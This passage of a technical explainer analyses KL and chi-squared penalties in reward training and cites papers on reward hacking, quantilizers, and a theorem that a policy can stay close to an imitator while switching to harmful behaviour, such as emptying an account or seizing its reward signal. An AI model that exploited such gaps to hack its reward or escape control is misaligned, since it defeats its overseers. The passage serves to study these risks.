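$$\chi^2(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The minimum chi-squared divergence needed to raise the probability of one kind of answer from $q$ to $p$ is $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$. Going from one in a million to 1% requires a divergence of 100, while going from 50% to 100% requires only 1. In the power-law example, the divergence is about 100,000 for the first row and about 100 million for the last, so raising the threshold increases the divergence the exploit requires.

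A chi-squared limit also controls errors in the reward. If $e(y)$ is the error in an answer's score, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]}$$

Suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates one answer by 100 points, and the reference model gives that answer one time in a million. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is then 0.1. If the policy gives the overrated answer 1% of the time, the average error on its answers is 1, almost exactly the most the inequality allows. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats, so a small KL divergence does not rule out a large error. The inequality gives no bound if the mean squared error is infinite, so the chi-squared penalty also fails when the errors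 have a heavy enough tail.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this inequality. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, which corresponds to penalising a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by at most about $1 + R/\beta$, whereas a pure KL penalty allows $\exp(R/\beta)$. In the test-suite example with $\beta$ = 0.05, the policy would tamper about 18 times in a million instead of 99.8% of the time.

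"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" proves that, with enough comparisons of the reference model's answers, its method, chi-squared preference optimization, does nearly as well as any policy at a small chi-squared divergence from the reference. The number of comparisons needed depends on that divergence, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that people's choices follow the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences.

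One of the paper's examples shows how the methods differ. The reward model is trained on $n$ comparisons of answers from the reference model. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe answer worth 0.5. It gives each of two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability $1/(2n)$, and otherwise gives an ordinary answer worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then mistake the worthless unusual answer for the best. If it does, with $n$ = 1,000 and $\beta$ = 0.05, the KL-penalised optimum gives that answer 96% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. The optimum under the mixed penalty gives that answer 0.5% of the time and nearly always gives the safe one.

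A larger $\beta$ would improve the KL policy considerably. At 0.15, it gives the safe answer 94% of the time, for a true reward of 0.47. Part of the mixed penalty's advantage is that a developer needn't choose $\beta$ so carefully, and the experiments also suggest this. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

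| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At DPO's usual settings (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. The mixed penalty did much better under long training or with a small $\beta$. But it also kept the policy at a much lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$, so the improvement could come from a better measure, a tighter constraint, or both.

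The chi-squared penalty restrains useful changes as strongly as harmful ones. Raising an excellent answer from one in 10,000 attempts to half of them produces a KL divergence of 3.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 2,500. Long answers make this worse because KL adds up over tokens, and the chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$. Any policy 10 nats from its reference therefore has a chi-squared divergence above 22,000. Estimates from samples are also noisy, because a few answers with very large probability ratios between the policy and the reference can dominate the average.

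### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can lead it into situations the reference policy never reached. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy is in a given situation and takes a given action. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin, and the proxy reward counts the cost of the drug. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range.

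They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ over the situations the reference visits. Let $a$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and $b$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$b \ge \frac{a - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the occupancy measures. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and a policy can shift its average by at most that times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $r$ = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing.

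The bound suggests a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty should be stronger when the proxy is less reliable. In practice $r$ is unknown, because measuring it requires the true reward. The occupancy measures also cannot be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference's, and use that network's output to estimate the ratio of the two measures. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

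They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for three of these environments. Higher is better, and the rewards for insulin and traffic are in thousands.

| Penalty | Chatbot (RLHF) | Insulin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL between actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared between actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
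| KL between occupancy measures | same as for actions | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | same as for actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |

For insulin, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered little. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing actions, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared remains. That choice made a difference of 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers also picked the best coefficient for each penalty by its true reward, which a developer couldn't do. But they found that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients.

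### A hard limit on the ratio

A quantilizer directly limits how much more probable any answer can become than it was under the reference model. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives to a penalty. It ranks the reference's answers by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. No answer becomes more than $1/f$ times as probable as before, so the expected harm is at most $1/f$ times the reference's, whatever form the harm takes. Best-of-$n$ sampling similarly multiplies an answer's probability by at most $n$.

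A quantilizer with $f$ = 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table uses these values as limits and shows the highest probability that a policy within each limit could give a rare answer.

| Limit | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 4.6 nats | 75% | 38% | 25% |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 32% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Ratio of 100 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

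A quantilizer can give up only a little reward. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, the top 1% of answers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.03 for the best policy at the same KL divergence. But a quantilizer can't make a rare skill common, and sampling enough answers to find the top fraction takes a lot of compute when $f$ is small.

The limit on harm doesn't guarantee a gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the reward is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of answers with rewards above a threshold falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. They tested this with best-of-$n$ sampling on artificial distributions, with $n$ up to 65,536. With bell-curve errors, utility kept rising. With six combinations of moderately heavy tails, it rose and then fell, and in five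 of them the decline began at an $n$ of around 100 or 1,000. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, utility never improved noticeably. A quantilizer that selects too strictly would likewise gain little utility over the reference model, although its limit on harm would still hold.

Dai and colleagues also set a hard limit, giving the lowest possible value to tokens that were unsupported by the reward model's training data, rather than by the reference model. They compared this method with KL penalties and with two cautious ways of combining four reward models. One uses the lowest of the four scores, and the other accounts for how much the scores vary. They did not compare it with a chi-squared penalty.

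A limit relative to a reference policy also depends on having a good reference. If the reference does serious harm once in a thousand attempts, a hundredfold limit still allows it once in ten. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) considers cases without a good reference policy and corrects the reward instead. The method trains a policy on the proxy reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the rejected behaviour's score over raising the preferred one's. On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. It depends on the exploit appearing among the behaviours compared, so a few hundred comparisons would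 probably miss one that the policy uses once in 10,000 attempts.

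## Large changes of behaviour for a small total divergence

A limit on how far a policy may move from a reference model is only as good as that model, which is usually trained to predict what people would write. Developers who want a system never to do some harmful thing may know people who would never do it, but they can't calculate how likely those people are to take each possible action, so they train a model on those people's text and measure divergence from that model instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution undermines the protection, because a policy can stay within a small total divergence of the model and still behave in ways the people never would.

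### Close to the imitator but far from the people

Cohen and colleagues call the people the trusted policy, although developers only need to trust them to avoid X. The imitator, a model that predicts these people, serves as the reference.

Supervised training makes KL(trusted, imitator) small, but this direction hardly penalises an imitator for giving some probability to things the people never do. The KL penalty then keeps KL(policy, imitator) small. Even together, these two facts put no limit on KL(policy, trusted). The paper's proof uses distributions with only two outcomes, doing X and not doing X. For example:

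| | Probability of X | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0 | KL(trusted, imitator) = 0.001 nats |
| Imitator | 0.1% | KL(policy, imitator) = 0 |
| Trained policy | 0.1% | KL(policy, trusted) = infinite |

The infinite value exaggerates the danger here, because the policy does X no more often than the imitator would. The bigger worry is that reward training will amplify the imitator's small mistake. A policy can raise the probability of X from 0.1% to 10% with a divergence of only 0.37 nats from the imitator, by the single-event bound from the previous section.

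### What a careful predictor can't rule out

According to the paper's main theorem, this amplification can require only a small KL divergence even if the imitator is as good a predictor as possible. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data come in.

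Suppose such an imitator has learned from a thousand days of an office worker's email, and the next day it gains access to the company's bank account for the first time. Some program predicts the worker's emails very well. A second program behaves identently until the account becomes available, then empties it. Both fit the thousand days equally well, so the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If describing the change in behaviour takes 20 more bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

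Because that weight is so small, someone who sampled actions from the imitator would almost never see the account emptied. But a policy that behaves like the twin is only 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, from the imitator, no matter how many actions it takes.

The theorem applies this construction to policies that maximise reward. Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let $h$ be the history so far. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy with an expected utility above $v$ and a total divergence of

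$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \xi) < \big[\,d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))\,\big]\ln 2$$

Here $\xi$ is the imitator, which also predicts how the world responds to the policy's actions. $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and $U$ is the utility function that the policy maximises. The divergence covers all of the policy's later actions, under whatever observations make it largest. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That bound also holds, but the proof supports this tighter one.)

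The terms add up to the extra length of the twin programs. $K(E)$ covers the code for recognising the event, and $K(U)$ the code for stating what to maximise. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search through possible actions, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term covers a number used to check whether the search has found a good enough policy. Cohen and colleagues note that one can choose $v$ to make this number simple, perhaps with some loss of utility. For a history with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, a power of two within a factor of two of the ideal number takes about 20 bits to write down, plus a few to mark where it ends.

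The bound does not depend on how averse the trusted people are to X. If they would never empty the account, but nothing in the data shows that, a policy can still empty it at this KL divergence.

### Why reward-maximising behaviour is simple

In this argument, a behaviour is simple if a short program produces it. A program that searches all sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward can be short, even if the resulting plan is complicated. The utility function is also short if it only adds up rewards that arrive as observations.

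Cohen and colleagues regard near-maximal reward as dangerous because an agent could secure the highest reward permanently by thwarting human control and setting its own reward signal. If unsafe strategies like this are the only way to get near-maximal reward permanently, a safety penalty must at least prevent near-maximal reward. By the theorem, a KL limit does this only if it is tighter than the bound.

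It is less clear whether the bound is tight enough to matter in practice. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small but don't estimate it. If the four terms came to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of code, the bound would be 693 nats, far above the budgets of 10 or 20 nats that appear in experiments. The result is strong because the bound doesn't grow with how long the agent runs after the switch. With a penalty of $\beta$ = 0.1, a switch that added 693 nats of divergence would reduce the reward by 69 points once. If the new behaviour earned 0.01 more per step, it would make up that loss after about 7,000 steps.

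### A cost paid once

A small example shows why the total divergence stops growing. Suppose the reference gives 99.9% weight to an ordinary teacher, who leaves each reply empty with an independent probability of 1%, and 0.1% weight to a teacher who never says anything. The table gives the total divergence of an always-silent policy from this reference and from one that gives all its weight to the ordinary teacher.

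| Silent replies in a row | Reference that allows for a silent teacher | Reference certain of an ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 2 | 6.8 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 3 | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 100 | 6.9 nats | 460.5 nats |

After two silent replies, the first reference gives most of its weight to the silent teacher, so it predicts a third silence with a probability of about 91%. Each later silence therefore adds very little to the total divergence. A pretrained language model similarly continues whatever pattern it finds in the text so far, which is also why forcing a few opening words could lead safety-trained models to give a harmful answer.

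The agent can also choose when to diverge from the imitator. Divergence adds up step by step, so an agent that copies the imitator until a suitable event occurs still has its whole budget left.

Cohen and colleagues write that other measures of distance behave much worse than KL. They prove this for total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. Moving 10 percentage points to an action adds the same amount to this distance whether the reference gave the action 30% or nothing. The best policy under such a limit therefore moves probability only to reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL at least rules out actions that the reference gives zero probability. But not every alternative is worse than KL. In the silent-teacher example, a quantilizer that allows no episode to become more than 100 times as probable as under the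 reference would permit total silence at most 10% of the time.

### More data from trusted people

In the theorem, the amount of data matters mainly through $K(E)$, although developers might expect a looser limit to become safe because more demonstrations help the imitator predict the people better. Once an event has happened in the data, the imitator has seen how people respond to it, so a policy must wait for an event that hasn't happened before. As simple events run out, the remaining ones take longer to describe, so $K(E)$ rises.

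Simple events that have never happened before run out very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that "it is now step $T$" always describes a new event, and however late it is, some later $T$ has a very short description, such as $10^{100}$.

The proof guarantees only that a simple event will happen eventually. After step one billion, the next step with an equally simple number may be step ten billion, and an agent that stops earlier will never reach it. Ordinary novelty is the more practical concern. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets. A language model faces similar novelty when it receives a new tool or reads a date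 later than any in its training data.

### The silent teacher

To see whether this happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

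They first tried the usual penalty on every token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a larger coefficient the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit on the KL divergence into the policy. At each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use, and the program mixes the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount. They raised the budget gradually to 10 or 20 nats per episode over the first half of training.

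With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Mixtral then tended to continue the pattern with an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. A cheerful reply would score higher, but empty exchanges are short, so many more of them fit into the episode. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its allowed divergence on the first few replies, and staying silent after that added very little. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its allowed divergence on the switch to silence, only partly succeeded, and had too little left to change the spacing.

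GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

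So the reward training made the teacher worse even under a KL limit that sounds strict. Gao and colleagues had found that true reward eventually falls as KL grows, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may happen because training amplifies simple behaviours.

They also argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Always adopting a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 produces a divergence of 10 nats, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The inference is plausible but loose. The 10-nat agent was silent only some of the time, so it could have stayed within 10 nats even if such silence were much rarer under Mixtral. Nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, and web text may well contain many broken transcripts with empty turns.

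### Total divergence and divergence per token

Developers often report KL per token, which falls when the same total budget is spread over a longer conversation. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens instead of 256, and the lower average did not make them behave more like the reference. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Although 20 nats over 512 tokens is the same average as 10 nats over 256, the larger total let the agent complete the switch, and the longer episode gave it more time afterwards.

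They conclude that practitioners should think in terms of total divergence. This matters more for agents that work for hours than for chatbots. With a fixed limit of 0.01 nats per token, an agentic episode of 100,000 tokens can diverge by 1,000 nats in total. That would allow a twin program with more than 1,400 extra bits, enough to specify a fairly elaborate change of behaviour. The per-token average can also hide the switch completely. An agent that used 20 nats to switch early in such an episode, and then followed the reference, would raise the average by 0.0002 nats per token.

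Capping the KL divergence at each token prevents a large divergence at the start, but the policy can still diverge slightly at many steps. Suppose the reference model starts some unwanted pattern once in 100,000 steps and tends to continue it once started. A cap of 0.01 nats per step lets the policy start the pattern about once in 440 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the policy then has a 99% chance of starting it, compared with 2% for the reference.

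A fixed limit on total divergence also restricts useful changes. An agent allowed only 20 nats over 100,000 tokens has very little room for those that slightly affect many of its decisions. No single number can distinguish an agent that works a little better throughout from one that changed its aims in the first minute.

### Objections

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and no developer trains anything like it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But a short program can be slow, and the short search program in the proof could take longer than the age of the universe to run.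 A network can give noticeable probability only to behaviour it can compute, which may exclude the most dangerous plans until models become much better at planning.

Real imitators may also give less probability to unexpected actions than the theorem assumes. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts on simulated control tasks, including opening a door with a robot hand. The networks predicted a bell curve over possible movements. The curve's width shrank almost to zero in situations unlike the demonstrations, where a good predictor should be unsure.

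A reference like that makes the KL penalty for a change of behaviour very large. Shifting a bell curve by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.5 nats if its standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. The large penalty would block the low-divergence switches in the theorem, but it also ties the policy to the imitator's predictions where the imitator has the least data. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They got much better results with a reference that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, but that reference has the kind of uncertainty that Cohen and colleagues say a reward-maximising agent can exploit.

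Small networks trained on a few demonstrations may tell us little about language models, but Mixtral also continued the silent pattern readily. The teacher experiment therefore supports part of the argument, that an imitator can give some probability to an unusual simple behaviour, which reward training then amplifies. It didn't test the premise that reward-maximising policies are simple. Silence was probably close to optimal, but it is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The harm was also mild, since a silent teacher is rude and useless but far less dangerous than an agent that seizes control of its reward.

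In the conference version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still write that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularised to a purely predictive model. Published recipes contradict this, since several developers have dropped the fixed reference and others use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. A fine-tuned reference still imitates whoever wrote its examples, so the theorem's concern also applies there. Where there is no reference penalty, the policy can change its behaviour without having to keep its divergence from a reference small.

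### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates probabilities. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help.

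Suppose two models are plausible, with weights of 70% and 30%, and the first is correct.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (correct) | 90% | 10% | 0 | |
| Second model | 60% | 10% | 30% | |
| Bayesian average | 81% | 10% | 9% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 10% | 0 | 30% |

The demonstrator never takes action C. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of only 2.4 nats from the Bayesian average, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

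If the correct model is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

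A model enters the plausible set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models at least as probable, itself included. For the correct model to stay in the set throughout with probability $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ must be below $\delta$ times that model's prior weight. If the prior weight is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million. A realistic model of a person would start with a far smaller weight, so the set would have to include a vast number of alternatives, which would lead to more disagreement and more requests for help.

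The requests do become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking add up to a finite number over all time. This would allow the probability to fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. They also tested the method on a toy problem, in which an imitator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients and has about half a million candidate models of the human adviser. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

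The toy problem is easy because a computer can list every candidate model. Nobody knows how to do this for language. Training by prediction produces one network, whose probabilities average over the possibilities that the pessimistic imitator needs to keep separate. Several networks trained independently could approximate the set of plausible models, but they might all share the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. They report no experiments with a pessimistic reference, and they know of no state-of-the-art language model trained in this way.

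The method would also limit what the agent can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge a wider range of results than methods, so someone might reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and describe their method as a way to get decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, not the best performance possible.

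A commenter in the same discussion suggested improving the ordinary penalty by applying it at several scales, to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens. The summary of a conversation full of empty replies might be improbable even if each reply was easy to predict. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether summaries of bad behaviour are less probable.

### Later work

The theorem doesn't imply that imitation itself is dangerous, because the imitator rarely shows the behaviour that reward training amplifies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behaviour. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the cautious approach to guardrails by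 searching for plausible but pessimistic hypotheses about harm. They also list open problems that must be solved before the theory can be used in practice.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL limit. Its agent believes rewards could be as low as $-L$, a large negative number, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn strategies it would not have explored.

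This design uses the theorem's reasoning to constrain the agent. After a simple event happens for the first time, an open-minded predictor can't rule out that something terrible follows, just as the imitator couldn't rule out the twin program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers an event $E$ before a mentor has done so, provided that $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$ for some constant $C$. Each extra bit needed to describe the event therefore doubles the required $L$, and a larger $L$ also raises the proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety.

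Nobody has tested the agent, and it is no easier to compute than the pessimistic imitator. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it can't bring about a simple new outcome that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

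## Diversity of answers and faults inherited from the reference

Even a policy that reaches the optimum of the penalised objective carries over the reference's preferences between answers. If we write the formula for the optimum for two answers to the same prompt and divide one by the other, the normalising sum cancels. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

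The log-odds of the two answers under the optimal policy equal their log-odds under the reference plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

Suppose the reference gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%. If both earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the split stays at 90:10 for any $\beta$. If B earns 0.1 more than A and $\beta$ is 0.02, B's odds grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and its share rises to 94%. The table shows B's share at the optimum for other values.

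| B's reward advantage | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 15% | 99.96% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 58% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 94% | over 99.99% |

The two answers are equally likely when B's advantage is $\beta \ln 9$, which is 0.044 at $\beta$ = 0.02. Both answers keep at least a 10% share only if B's advantage is between 0 and 0.088. At $\beta$ = 0.001, the upper limit falls to 0.0044.

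### Faults that the penalty protects

If A is a common misconception, B is the truth and the reward model gives them equal reward, the optimal policy repeats the misconception 90% of the time, like the reference. Even when the reward favours the truth, the penalty discourages the correction. A policy that gives B 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the reference, so its penalty is 0.18 at $\beta$ = 0.1. That policy is optimal only when the reward for B is 0.44 higher than the reward for A.

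Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the trained model inherits the reference's bias even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. On questions of opinion, they want the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. If 60% of people prefer B to A, the Bradley-Terry model gives B a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With the 90:10 reference, the optimal policy gives B only 14% of the time at $\beta$ = 1, but 87% of the time at $\beta$ = 0.1. A $\beta$ of about 0.16 would give 60%, but the right value depends on the reference's odds and the size of the majority, so no single $\beta$ works for every prompt.

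In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference gives one answer almost all the probability, and the policy then gives the other almost none, whatever people prefer. If 90% of people prefer an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta$ = 1 gives it 8% of the time. In their experiments with OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the reference often gave one answer in a generated pair nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, since each extra token lowers a text's probability.

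That measurement probably exaggerates the danger to minority opinions. People can word one opinion in thousands of ways, and the opinion's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Two particular texts can therefore differ in probability by a factor of a billion even if the opinions they express are equally common in the reference model's answers.

Xiao and colleagues show that switching to another f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL and chi-squared, doesn't remove the bias. The regulariser they derive to match people's preferences is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are and doesn't involve the reference model. But without the reference, OPT-1.3B produced incoherent text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Nearly all possible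 strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model does not score them low enough to exclude them.

The researchers' practical method uses the entropy term for outputs that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at $\beta$ = 1, it reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of the mismatch remained. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the best setting reduced it from 1.53 to 1.33, but the average answer grew from 131 to 256 tokens.

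### Rewards that compensate for the reference

Another approach keeps the penalty and changes the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and $\beta$ = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral reply only 23% of the time. If the developer exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, that share rises to 69%, and the user's average utility increases from 1.23 to 1.69.

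Wang and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses rewards between 0 and a limit $B$, knowing that training will produce the KL-penalised optimum for those rewards. They prove that the best choice gives the full reward $B$ to every answer whose utility is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average utility under the resulting policy. Raising one answer's reward takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so it increases average utility exactly when that answer is better than the current average. The limit $B$ also caps how far any answer's probability can rise.

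With two answers, tripling the reward gap has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. With more answers, if the original reward is accurate, shaping yields less utility than a smaller $\beta$ does at the same divergence. In the three-answer example from the second section, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, the threshold reward with $B$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 1 yields an average utility of 1.67 at a divergence of 0.87 nats. The original reward with $\beta$ = 0.9 yields 1.74 at almost the same divergence. The argument for shaping therefore depends on errors in the reward, which the model can exploit less when the reward is bounded.

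In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the reward to steer the model's choice of tokens as it wrote, without training the model. They first found the best reward strength, $1/\beta$, for the unshaped method, then added a smoothed version of the threshold. The average reward rose in all six comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.32. GPT-4 judged the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones 67% of the time, but because ties count, two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The tests measured general helpfulness, so they don't show whether shaping would correct a political bias.

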